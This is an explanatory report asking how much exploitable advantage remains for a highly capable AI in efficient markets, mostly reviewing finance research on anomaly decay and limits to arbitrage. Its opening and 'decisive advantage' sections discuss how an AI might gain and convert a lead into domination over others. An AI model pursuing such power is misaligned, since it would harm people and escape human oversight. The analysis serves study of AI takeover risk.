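# How Much Decisive Advantage Is Left to Find in an Efficient World

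## What "efficient" means and what a decisive advantage would be

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that the price of a widely traded asset already reflects the available information about it, so nobody can expect unusual profits from trading on that information. Economists developed it for shares and bonds, but others have since stretched it into a general expectation that when a large gain is available, somebody has usually taken it already. Someone reasoning this way would doubt that a twenty-dollar bill on the pavement was real, because somebody would already have picked up a real one.

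In debates about AI, this expectation becomes an argument about how much a very capable machine could win by cleverness. Many people and firms already spend their days looking for ways to get rich, build better technology or gain power. If an action that took little effort or money could bring a large gain in any of these, one of them should have found it already. A newcomer, however clever, should therefore expect only small gains. A lever, in this report, is a high-yield action that nobody has used yet. According to the argument, few levers remain, and none is big enough to put its finder in charge of everyone else.

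For some markets this is close to right. How far it reaches beyond them depends on what "efficient" means.

### How trading uses knowledge up

In arbitrage, traders profit from a price difference and shrink it in the process. Suppose a share sells for $10.00 on one exchange and $10.05 on another. A trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one, making five cents a share before costs. The buying pushes the lower price up and the selling pushes the higher one down, until the gap no longer covers the trader's costs.

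Knowledge works in much the same way. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on what superhuman intelligence would mean, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loved Super Mario Bros. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too, so knowing about it gives him no advantage. If nobody in finance had heard of it and the shares stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, and its own orders would raise the price. One fact yields a limited amount of money because trading on it removes the underpricing that made it profitable.

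That is why an amateur's brilliant trading idea is usually worth nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by foreseeing, before other traders did, how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

The mechanism works only when people want the money, can make the trade, and move the price by making it. If any of these conditions is missing, an obvious gap can last for years.

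### Efficient relative to whom?

The efficient market hypothesis describes a relation between a price and the person who hopes to beat it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices". Economists who accept the hypothesis do not believe that prices are perfect forecasts. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* generalises the idea to any agent. An agent is efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it makes no real error that you can reliably identify beforehand. For estimates (epistemic efficiency), this means you cannot predict whether they will be too high or too low. For actions (instrumental efficiency), it means the agent's choice serves its own goals at least as well as the best alternative you can think of.

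If a vastly more advanced civilisation estimated how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, its answer would be wrong, but you would have no good reason to expect it to be 10 percent too low because the aliens forgot how light hydrogen is. Similarly, the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly all human players, so when one of his moves looks odd to them, they should ask what they have missed. He is not efficient at all relative to the chess program Stockfish.

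This weakens much of the argument that only scraps are left to find. The evidence for efficient markets comes from human traders and the software they have used so far, so it doesn't show what a better forecaster would find.

Efficiency in estimates also doesn't guarantee efficiency in actions. Arbital's entry points out that market prices are not a means of choosing among strategies, since nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get back a reactor design that no engineer could improve. The best-documented efficiency, that of short-term prices in heavily traded assets, is epistemic and so concerns estimates, while levers are mostly a matter of actions.

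One commenter on the entry objects that full efficiency is a threshold of little practical interest, since a machine can matter a great deal by being smarter than people in only some ways. This seems right for levers, because finding one requires superiority in only one domain.

### Correct, unbeatable, well run

People who argue about efficiency often treat three different claims as one: that prices are correct, that you cannot beat the market, and that the world is well run.

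A price can turn out to be badly wrong even when traders can't expect to profit from it. Suppose a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and a 50 percent chance of staying put. The expected change is zero (0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15), so neither buying nor selling has an expected profit. But half the time, the price will turn out to have been off by $10 or more.

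Even when every competent observer can see which way a price is wrong, there may be no way to profit from the error. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a boom town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 optimists who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 level-headed fund managers who expect a fall. The managers would like to sell the houses short, which means borrowing them, selling them now and buying them back later at a lower price, but nobody can do that with a house. So the managers stay away, the optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, and the price ends up predictably too high. Prices don't stay predictably too low, because an obviously underpriced house would attract a buyer within days.

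The claim that the world is well run is far stronger, and the logic of arbitrage does not support it. Yudkowsky's main example is a simplified picture of academic research, in which researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige. Suppose a project would add a hundred years of healthy life for every dollar spent but bring neither citations nor prestige. A researcher who cares more about health than about a career cannot get a grant for it, and a funder who cares cannot find a qualified researcher willing to take the grant, so no single well-meaning person can fix the system. Although the system is terrible at saving lives, an outsider cannot get rich or famous in it by being more sensible, because people already compete fiercely for every journal slot and grant dollar.

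Companies show a milder form of the same thing. Arbital's entry notes that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires a chief executive whom many traders had considered a mistake for years. The traders could price in the mistake but had no power to fire the executive.

Yudkowsky also cites Japanese monetary policy. He thought the Bank of Japan had made a serious mistake by creating too little money. Japanese asset prices rose sharply as soon as news came that the bank would create more, so investors evidently understood the mistake too. Correcting it offered an enormous and visible gain, but only the central bank could do so.

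Badly run systems hold large unused gains, which the argument from efficiency tends to overlook. But capturing those gains often requires an office, a licence or a solution to a coordination problem, and cleverness alone does not provide these. Someone looking for an advantage would have to supply both missing parts at once, hold the office, or want something that the incumbents are not competing for. Some also argue that the pace at which improvements spread depends more on organisations than on ideas.

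### The reward that has to remain

Arbitrage cannot eliminate every mispricing, even in the most efficient market. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why with a paradox.

Suppose prices reflected everything that anyone knew. Traders who paid for research would do no better than those who only looked at prices, so they would stop paying for it. But once nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and anyone who spent a little on research could beat the market. Some traders would then start doing research again, so neither state can last.

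Their solution is a market in which prices reveal only part of traders' information. In their model, a risky asset pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Any trader can learn *θ* by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can observe *ε*, which is luck. Traders who have not paid see only the price and try to work out *θ* from it. They cannot do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect good news or a small supply of shares. Economists call this randomness noise. In real markets it comes largely from noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, and informed traders profit from their losses.

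As more traders buy the information, the benefit of having it falls. The price gives more away, and there are fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. People switch between the two groups until both do equally well. If *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk, the balance holds when

e^(2*ac*) = Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | *θ*)

The right-hand side compares uncertainty about the asset's payoff for someone who sees only the price and someone who has paid for *θ*. The left-hand side rises with the cost of the information. So for the trader who would buy it, the information missing from prices is worth exactly what it costs to find. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

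The model also gives the size of the remainder. Let *n* be the variance of *θ* divided by the variance of *ε*, which measures how good the purchasable information is, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the price and *θ*. The share of the variation in *θ* that the price fails to reveal is then

1 − *ρ*² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

With *n* = 1 and 2*ac* = 0.1, about 10.5 percent of it is not reflected in prices. Halving the cost lowers that to about 5.1 percent. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because it has two effects that cancel exactly in this model. More noise makes prices less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, which draws in more researchers.

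### When one searcher's costs fall

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, all traders pay the same cost for information. Suppose instead that one small trader's cost falls to a tenth while everyone else's stays the same. Prices still reflect as much information as before, because that depends on the other traders' costs, so the small trader gets the same reward for a tenth of the cost. Once the others' costs fall too, more of them buy the information, prices reflect more of it, and the small trader's advantage disappears. An actor whose search costs suddenly fall far below its rivals' should therefore find new gains, and should expect to keep them until the rivals catch up.

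The same reasoning caps those gains. If others can buy the same information, a trader of ordinary size and risk appetite gains at most the difference between their cost of getting it and its own, which is never more than *c*. To gain more, the trader needs information that others cannot get at any price, which means predicting part of *ε*, which the model treats as luck. Much of the disagreement about superhuman forecasters is about how much of *ε* is in fact luck.

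Language models provide a rough test of the case where search is cheap, because they can read financial news for almost nothing. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4's scores for news items predicted how share prices drifted afterwards, especially for small companies and bad news. Returns from trading on these scores fell as more traders adopted language models. Other causes may have contributed, but the theory predicts such a decline.

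*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) starts from Grossman and Stiglitz. It argues that a language model creates value only if it cuts the cost of turning public text into probabilities by more than competing investors' tools do. Even then, the profits should last only where something slows competition, such as convoluted wording or thinly traded shares.

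Access to a model does not by itself give an investor an edge. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that large language models can beat the market, but not automatically or robustly when they run on their own. With simple conversational prompts, their calls were only marginally better than chance, and giving them company filings improved the results. The trial dates from before March 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the newest models could do. It is somewhat better evidence that an investor gains little from asking a question that every other investor can ask.

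### How much of luck is luck

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes to Anderson and Lawrence, two critics of the idea that AI could rapidly become dominant, the view that extra intelligence would soon do little to improve forecasts. On this view, the world is so complex that the possibilities multiply as a forecaster looks further ahead, and the effort of evaluating them grows exponentially. Small measurement errors also grow with time, as they do in weather forecasts.

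Sotala accepts the limits but rejects the conclusion, because humans may be nowhere near the ceiling. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of neurons all constrain human intelligence. It would be a strange coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out at the level those constraints happen to allow.

Sotala cites as evidence the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, called "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting and had many questions to answer, so they probably did not weigh vastly more factors than the others. They forecast three times as far ahead without anything like an exponential increase in effort.

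This answers the claim of a tight ceiling, but little else. It only compares people with other people, and their accuracy on geopolitical questions still falls towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. Sotala also reports the judgement of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that the future value of an individual share is close to unpredictable, in the sense that experts have no stable cues to learn from. The reply is that predictability depends on who is predicting. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

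Sotala concedes that no AI could make a single plan covering every contingency, but expects an AI's advantage to come from adapting faster. A strong chess player likewise beats a novice without computing the whole game from the first move.

### From an advantage to a decisive one

A forecaster could take a fortune out of the stock market and still have to pay tax on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined something much stronger: a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Much thinking about AI policy, as pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes, assumes that a big enough lead in AI would amount to one. (Whether AI progress is likely to hand anyone such a lead is something that Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky have disputed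 for years.)

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* argues that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy. A state does not dominate a rival that can destroy it in return. It may also have to be safe from every other attack the rival could mount, now or later.

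Wealth alone is therefore far from a decisive advantage. Money buys only what other people agree to sell, and courts, tax offices and armies can still act against its owner. A technological lead isn't enough either if rivals can copy the technology, steal it or strike back before its holder has used it.

Whether a lever could give its finder a decisive advantage depends on its size, life and conversion. Size is how much advantage it yields, life is how long that advantage lasts once someone uses or reveals it, and conversion is whether the gains can become power over others. For the hedge fund that discovers Super Mario, the size is about $14 a share on however many shares it can buy before the price catches up. The life is how long the price takes to catch up. The conversion is poor because the fund gains only money.

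How long an advantage lasts has to be judged against how long it takes to convert into power. An advantage that lasts a week is useless if conversion takes ten years, but may be enough if it takes an afternoon. Size can't make up for a failure to convert, either. An outsider who knew exactly how to run the Bank of Japan had knowledge worth a fortune and no way to use it. Assessing any real advantage therefore means establishing whether it lasts long enough to be converted and, if it lay unused for long, what kept everyone else from using it.

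## Published stock-market predictors: how fast a known edge fades

Finance journals provide an unusually good record of what happens to an advantage after it is published. Between 1973 and 2016, the leading journals published more than 200 company traits that had forecast which shares would do better than others. Economists call such a trait a predictor, or an anomaly if the standard account of risk does not explain its returns. Each paper described, in effect, a way to make money, so researchers can compare what it earned before and after the publication date. They can't do this for advantages that are kept secret.

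### How researchers test a predictor

One published predictor is inventory growth. Companies that have been accumulating unsold goods tend to have poor share returns afterwards. To test this, a researcher uses decades of records to rank all companies by how fast their inventories grew. The researcher then calculates what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of companies with the slowest growth, selling short the fifth with the fastest, and repeating this whenever new figures came in.

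Suppose the bought shares rise by 1.2 percent in a month and the shorted shares by 0.6 percent. The strategy earns the difference of 0.6 percent, or 60 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent). A general rise or fall in the market affects both sides about equally and mostly cancels out, so the result measures how well the trait separates good shares from bad ones.

Next, the researcher divides the average monthly return by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone could move that average. If the trait is worthless, this ratio, called the t-statistic, falls above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. But many people have tried many traits, and journals mostly print the ones that worked. Part of the return reported for published predictors is therefore luck, and that part disappears in new data even if nobody trades on them. To measure how fast traders use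 up a published edge, researchers have to subtract the luck first.

### Ninety-seven predictors before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies, using only public data, and followed them until 2013. They compared each predictor's performance across three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of that study's data and its journal publication, and the years after publication. The gap lasted 56 months on average. During it, luck in the original data could no longer inflate the predictor's performance, but most traders had not yet heard of the predictor.

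The average predictor earned 58.2 basis points a month in the original sample, 40.2 between the end of that sample and publication, and 26.4 after publication. McLean and Pontiff also compared each predictor with its own earlier record, and estimated declines of 15.0 basis points before publication and 33.7 after it, or 26 percent and 58 percent of the original return.

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" attributes at most 26 percentage points of the decline in predictors' returns to luck, and at least the remaining 32 to traders who learned from the papers. These figures are limits because some traders see a paper years before a journal prints it. Trading in the affected shares had already picked up between the end of a paper's data sample and its publication, so early readers may have caused part of the 26-point decline.

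The return partly survives between the end of the original data and publication, then drops after publication, which looks like a pricing error that traders hear about and partly correct. If the predictors were only luck, the whole return should have vanished as soon as the original data ended. Nor does the drop fit a return that is fair compensation for risk, because publicity would give investors no reason to change their portfolios and the return should have carried on as before.

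McLean and Pontiff also looked for other signs of these traders. Trading volume in the affected shares was 18.7 percent higher after publication, after they adjusted for the general growth in trading. In the original samples, short sellers had borrowed and sold slightly more of the stocks that followers of the recipes would short than of those they would buy, a difference of 0.14 percent of shares outstanding. After publication the difference was about 0.46 percent. The returns of published predictors also began to move together, as they would if the same funds were moving money in and out of all of them.

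Predictors with large returns lost roughly the same proportion of them after publication as predictors with small returns. For every extra 10 basis points a predictor had earned in the original sample, it lost about 5.5 more after publication. The remaining returns were concentrated in stocks that are expensive or risky to trade, such as those of small companies and those whose prices swing for reasons specific to the company.

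### From 68 basis points to 4

McLean and Pontiff measured returns before trading costs, and many of those returns come from decades when markets worked quite differently. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) corrects for both in a larger set of 204 anomalies. The table applies its averages to a fund that buys $1 billion of shares and shorts another $1 billion.

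| What the average includes | Basis points a month | Dollars a month | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample, before trading costs | 68 | 6.8 million | 81.6 million |
| Original sample, after trading costs | 44 | 4.4 million | 52.8 million |
| After publication, after trading costs | 9 | 0.9 million | 10.8 million |
| After publication and after 2005, after trading costs | 4 | 0.4 million | 4.8 million |

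The trading cost here is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which you can buy and sell a share at the same moment. Chen and Velikov charged half the spread on every trade. For a well-known company the spread may be a penny on a $20 share, but anomaly portfolios hold many obscure companies. In 2014 the portfolios paid an average spread of 67 basis points, about four times the average on the New York Stock Exchange.

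Even in the years the original papers studied, the strategies earned 68 basis points a month before trading costs but lost 7 after them if followed exactly as published. The 44 in the table assumes a more careful trader, who sticks to shares that are cheaper to trade, re-ranks less often, or keeps a share until its rank has clearly slipped. So traders could never have captured a good part of the advantage that the journals reported.

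The largest drop in the return after costs, from 44 basis points to 9, comes at publication. Costs fell too, from 17 to 7, but the return before costs fell from 61 to 16. Rival traders did not cause all of this drop. For each anomaly, Chen and Velikov chose whichever of up to 21 cheaper versions had done best in the original sample. The best of many versions has usually also been lucky, so the 44 is somewhat too high. The last drop, from 9 to 4, comes from leaving out the years before electronic trading took over.

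A billion-dollar fund would do worse than the table suggests. The 4 basis points come from portfolios that may put as much money into a tiny company as into a very large one, which a big fund can't do without moving prices against itself. When holdings were weighted by company size, the average anomaly lost 2 basis points a month, or $200,000 for this fund. Borrowing shares to short them typically costs another 10 to 20 basis points a month, or $1 million to $2 million, which Chen and Velikov did not count.

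Chen and Velikov estimate that if the fund picked an anomaly at the 90th percentile, it would now earn between 6 and 10 basis points a month after costs, down from 91 in the original sample. Before 2006, combining many anomalies into one strategy earned about 180 basis points a month after costs, but the best of their combinations has earned around 20 since then. That is still $2 million a month on the fund's $1 billion, before subtracting the costs they left out. They do not rule out a better strategy, and they cite a more elaborate model that netted 210 basis points a month between 1991 and 2014, provided it could trade the very smallest companies.

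Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, separated the effect of time from the effect of company size. They used about 200 anomalies and defined larger stocks as those that together make up the top 90 percent of the market's value. The table gives the median anomaly's return in basis points a month, before trading costs.

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 48 | 19 |
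| Larger stocks only | 26 | 7 |

Excluding the years through 2005 cuts the return by about 60 percent, excluding the smaller companies cuts it by a little under half, and excluding both cuts it by about 85 percent. For anyone managing a large amount of money, the relevant figure is the one in the bottom right-hand corner, 7 basis points a month, which is less than 1 percent a year.

Even the best survivors may have been lucky. If no anomaly worked at all, the t-statistics of 200 of them would still scatter, with a variance of about 1. After 2005, among larger stocks, the actual variance was 1.09. By Chen and Welch's formula, the share of the differences between anomalies that reflects real merit is therefore

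1 − 1/1.09 ≈ 0.08

The best anomaly, based on the cash a company's operations bring in, earned 66 basis points a month. Keeping only the real share leaves about 6 if the typical anomaly is assumed to be worth nothing, or about 13 if it is assumed to be worth the small average return of all the anomalies. The second assumption has some support, since 67 percent of the anomalies still had positive returns and chance alone would give about half. Either way, very little is left for a great many funds to share.

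### Did publication do it?

A predictor's return can fall after publication even if no one trades on the paper. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists possible changes in the reward for bearing risk, volatility, trading costs, and the set of companies in the data, and notes that some of the fall may be chance. Each of these can produce much the same decline as investors copying the strategy.

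One way to check is to look at predictors that nobody published. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built about 29,000 ratios by dividing 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, by one another in every sensible way and doing the same with their yearly changes. For each published predictor they then picked, without using any theory, the ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 in the same years, usually about 6,000. To make the comparison fair, they rescaled every strategy to earn 100 basis points a month in the original sample.

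Afterwards the published predictors earned 53 and the mined ratios 51. Returns in both groups also followed similar patterns, rising just before the samples ended and falling over the next five years. If publication alone caused the decline, the mined ratios should have declined less.

The timing of the decline does not fit the idea that both groups were half luck to begin with. Chen and colleagues looked at the 20 kinds of ratio that stood out most in data from 1963 to 1980. Average returns on these ratios did not fall over the next 24 years, which would be very unlikely if half the original returns had been luck. After 2004 they dropped to about 40 percent of their original level. The researchers also mined the letters of companies' ticker symbols, which should contain no information, and the returns they found vanished as soon as the sample ended.

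So the edge was real, but it shrank in the 2000s. Cheaper and faster trading is one possible cause. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues ran a regression with a separate term for the years after 2004. That term accounted for about 60 of the original 100 basis points, and most predictors showed no further decline from being past the end of their sample. But McLean and Pontiff had earlier compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month, which removes anything that affected all of them at once, and still found a drop of 53 percent after publication.

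The two results conflict less than they seem to. The mined ratios mostly captured patterns that academics also wrote about, such as heavy investment, new share issues and growing inventories. A fund that traded on a paper about inventories would also have driven down the returns on thousands of unpublished ratios that pick out similar companies. Mined ratios are therefore a poor control group for the effect of publication, though they are good evidence that journal research was no better than data mining at finding edges that last. In the latest version of the paper, published and mined predictors perform similarly across most kinds of research, including work that starts from a theory of risk. Only predictors from papers that offered no firm explanation for them show signs of doing better.

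Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018) directly challenge the view that the edges were real. They tracked 36 accounting-based anomalies and found that returns were about 60 percent lower both before and after the original sample periods. Traders in the earlier years can't have been reacting to papers that nobody had written, so Linnainmaa and Roberts blame data mining. By contrast, Chen and Zimmermann put the part due to statistical bias at only 12 percent. Estimates of luck's share thus run from about an eighth to well over half, depending on the anomalies included and the test used.

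Foreign markets help narrow this down, because researchers found most anomalies in American data. *Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) tested 241 of them in 39 countries, using data from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, the average return fell from 74 basis points a month in the original sample to 47 before publication and 29 after it. None of the other 38 countries had a reliable decline. Their average return was 37 to 48 basis points a month in the original sample period and 42 to 56 after publication, depending on how the countries are grouped.

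If the American patterns had been flukes, they should not have worked in Germany or Canada. If American returns had declined only because the luck in the original results disappeared, they should have fallen to about the foreign level, assuming that the underlying mispricing is similar. They fell below it, which suggests that trading also reduced the returns, and that traders were more active in America than elsewhere.

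Jacobs and Müller considered whether foreign shares are harder to trade. When they restricted the comparison to companies larger than the median on the New York Stock Exchange, the American decline was still 66 percent and the foreign change was still close to zero. A foreign decline appeared only when they also limited the sample to anomalies that had been highly profitable both in the United States and abroad. That decline was 25 to 38 percent, against 76 to 82 percent in the United States. They conclude that barriers between national markets keep arbitrage money from spreading evenly. Returns in markets such as Tokyo and London stayed about the same for years after the anomalies were published in English-language journals.

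Traders probably caused a good part of the American decline, and luck some of the rest. It is harder to say how much of the traders' effect came from the papers and how much from cheaper trading. That question matters less for judging how much a newcomer could find than it does for academic finance, because either way a real edge existed and shrank when more people became able to take it.

### Years to learn, days to react

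The decline was slow. In McLean and Pontiff's data, returns did not fall during the first year after the original sample ended. They ran a little more than 20 basis points below their original level for the rest of the period before publication and for two years after it. The shortfall reached 41 and 43 basis points in the third and fourth years after publication, narrowed to 20.5 in the fifth, and averaged about 34 after that. The yearly figures are noisy, but a reader who acted on a new paper within a year or two could usually still earn much of the return.

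Momentum took longer still to fade. In 1993 Jegadeesh and Titman reported that stocks that had recently done well went on to beat recent losers by 1.0 to 1.5 percent a month. In 2001 they found that the return had risen since publication. But Chen and Welch found that among larger stocks after 2005, the median of 17 momentum predictors earned 5 basis points a month. Two variants that depend on the time of year still earned about 50 basis points, though strategies of this kind are known for sudden crashes that don't show up in an average.

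These speeds describe how fast investors learn that a kind of information matters. Once they have learned it, each new piece of that information enters prices much faster. Ivković and Zekhnini (2026), in *Publication Effect*, measured this change for 34 anomalies based on company accounts. Earlier researchers had usually started their simulated trades in the middle of the following year, to be sure the accounts were public. Ivković and Zekhnini instead identified the exact day each figure came out, for reports from 1994 to 2022, and tracked how the share price moved.

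Before an anomaly's publication, the shares its strategy would buy beat those it would short by about 19 basis points in the three days around an earnings report, then drifted further ahead over the next few months. The strategies had been profiting from that drift. After publication, the three-day difference was about 67 basis points and hardly any drift followed. The strategies' average monthly return fell from 53.2 to 18.8 basis points. To check that the result wasn't due to chance, Ivković and Zekhnini repeated the test 1,000 times with randomly chosen dates near the real ones and got differences close to zero.

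After publication, companies with a good signal in their accounts still went on to beat earnings expectations by about the same margin as before, but investors acted on the signal sooner. They did not just copy the published recipes. Some signals that had gone with high long-run returns predicted disappointing earnings in the next quarter. After publication, the shares those recipes would buy did worse in the days around the report than they had before. For the signals that best predicted good earnings, the three-day difference in returns widened by 182 basis points. Across the 34 anomalies, the correlation between how well a signal had predicted earnings and how far the reaction shifted was 0.8.

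This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's theory that prices become more informative when information gets cheaper. Company accounts had always been public, but working out which of thousands of possible ratios deserved attention was expensive, and the papers made the results available to everyone. But markets also became faster in general between 1994 and 2022. The main comparison has no separate term for this, so some of the effect attributed to publication may be due to computers.

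The reaction takes days here because somebody has to pull the right figures out of a long report and compare them with those of other companies. When a government office releases an inflation figure at a scheduled time, trading programs have their rules ready and prices move within a fraction of a second. Machines now compete over very small amounts of time to read public news first, but an edge from knowing what to look for in the news can last much longer.

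Inventory growth kept predicting stock returns long after investors could have discovered the pattern. Shorting companies with swelling inventories and buying the others earned about 66 basis points a month from 1963 to 1980, so a mechanical search of the accounts available in 1980 would have ranked the strategy near the top. It earned about 80 basis points a month from 1981 to 2004. Thomas and Zhang published the pattern in 2002, and from 2005 to 2022 the strategy earned about 18 basis points a month.

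For more than twenty years, a pattern was present in public records where anyone with patience and a computer could have found it, and whoever was trading on it had not eliminated it. This is evidence against the claim that someone must already have taken any large gain. But the reported returns may overstate the gain. They are before trading costs and give small companies the same weight as large ones, and bid-ask spreads in the 1980s were several times what they are today. A small investor who traded rarely might have done very well for two decades, but a large fund would have moved the prices of those small companies against itself long before it became powerful. The record also covers only patterns that someone eventually published, and the people with the most to gain from finding a pattern had little reason to publish it.

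## Price gaps that persist although everyone can see them

The inventory pattern lasted because few investors knew to look for it, but other price gaps have lasted for months or years while newspapers wrote about them and textbooks used them as examples. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for whatever stops traders from closing such gaps. If something other than ignorance keeps a gap open, a sharper trader may be no better placed to close it, so a large, visible gap isn't proof that someone slightly sharper than the rest could make a fortune.

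### 3Com and Palm: no shares to borrow

In early 2000 the American network-equipment maker 3Com owned Palm, which made fashionable handheld organisers. On 2 March 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95 percent to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares, plus something for the rest of 3Com, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

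Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, did the subtraction with that day's closing prices, $81.81 for 3Com and $95.06 for Palm:

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −63.16

At those prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion in total. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the mistake the next day, but the value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

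To profit, a trader would borrow 1.525 Palm shares, sell them, buy one 3Com share and keep the remaining $63.16. Once 3Com had distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, the trader would return them to the lender and still have both the $63.16 and a share in the rest of 3Com. The trade didn't depend on what Palm was really worth.

Profiting from the gap between the prices of 3Com and Palm required borrowing Palm shares to sell short. 3Com could not lend its 95 percent because it had not registered those shares for public trading. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of the rest had generally agreed not to lend to short sellers straight after the sale, and small investors held many of the others in accounts not set up for lending. Short sellers had borrowed and sold 19 percent of the publicly traded shares by mid-March and 45 percent a month later. The figure reached 148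 percent in July, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap narrowed as more shares became available. It closed in May, when 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved its plan to spin off Palm, so doubt about the plan had also helped to keep the gap open.

Traders could use options to bet against Palm without borrowing shares, but option prices already included the cost of the shortage. Buying the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and selling someone else the right to buy it at that price, has the same payoff as a short sale. On 17 March, when Palm shares cost $55.25, this amounted to selling them for $39.12. Lamont did find a few moments when the trade was still worthwhile, and he made money, but he and Thaler suspect that orders of a few million dollars would have used up the opportunity.

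The $22 billion also overstates the available profit. Palm's price was about $41 too high relative to 3Com's, and the public held 26.5 million Palm shares. Someone who borrowed each of those shares once, at no charge, and sold it short would have made about $1.1 billion.

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the prices were rational. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them out, for fees of about 25 percent a year in April and 50 percent after 9 May. Palm shares held by 3Com earned no such fees. If a year's lending brings in $28 on a $100 share, an identical share that can't be lent is worth only $72. Once Cherkes and colleagues also account for the chance that 3Com would cancel the spinoff, the negative value implied for the rest of 3Com disappears.

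Lamont and Thaler had a reply to part of this. However many times a share is lent on, someone ends up owning it without lending it, and that person has overpaid. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle and suggest that such owners doubted the plan would go through. The dispute hardly matters to anyone hoping to profit, because neither side thinks there was easy money to be made.

### Royal Dutch and Shell: no closing date

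Under a 1907 agreement, the Dutch and British oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell ran as one business and split its net cash flow 60 to 40, while their shares traded separately. The share prices should have kept to a fixed ratio. Investors could easily borrow either company's shares to sell short. Yet De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found that between 1980 and 2002 the prices deviated from that ratio by 10 percent on average, and by as much as 36 percent in one direction and 20 percent in the other.

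Froot and Dabora (1998) showed in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* that twin stocks such as Royal Dutch and Shell each tended to follow the market where they traded most. When the London market rose over a month, Shell tended to rise relative to Royal Dutch. Differences in how investors' dividends were taxed explained only part of this.

Palm traders knew roughly when their bet would pay off, but nobody could exchange Royal Dutch shares for Shell shares, so nothing forced those two prices together by any particular date. Traders who bet on the two prices converging faced noise-trader risk, the danger that the investors who created a mispricing will make it worse before it closes. At Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, the gap between the two share prices was 10 percent in January 1980, 39 percent in August 1981 and just under 5 percent in May 1983. A trader who bet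 on convergence in January 1980 had to withstand large losses in 1981 before the bet paid off.

De Jong and colleagues tested how much a trader gains from being able to wait by simulating trades in twelve such pairs. Each trade opened when the gap reached 10 percent and closed when it fell to 5. When the trader had to give up after a month, 140 of 288 trades lost money. With no time limit, none of the 112 completed trades lost money, though the longest took about five years. The second count leaves out trades that were still open when the data ended, which makes the result look somewhat better than it was. Still, the trader with unlimited time used the same rule and the same information as the one with a month.

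Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, made this bet in the 1990s. John Meriwether, widely considered the best bond trader of his generation, led the fund, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, LTCM shorted the more expensive Royal Dutch shares and bought Shell shares. The position lost a little money every day the gap stayed the same, because financing it cost more than the extra dividends brought in. But LTCM expected a change in British tax law to remove much of the reason for the gap.

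Small price differences pay well only with borrowed money. In early 1998 LTCM held about $27 of assets for each dollar of its own, roughly what the five largest investment banks averaged at the end of that year. Suppose a trader is short $100 million of Royal Dutch and long the same amount of Shell, and Royal Dutch's premium relative to Shell rises from 10 percent to 20 percent. If Shell's price doesn't change, the trader loses about $9 million, more than twice the $3.7 million of capital that backs a $100 million position at 27 to 1.

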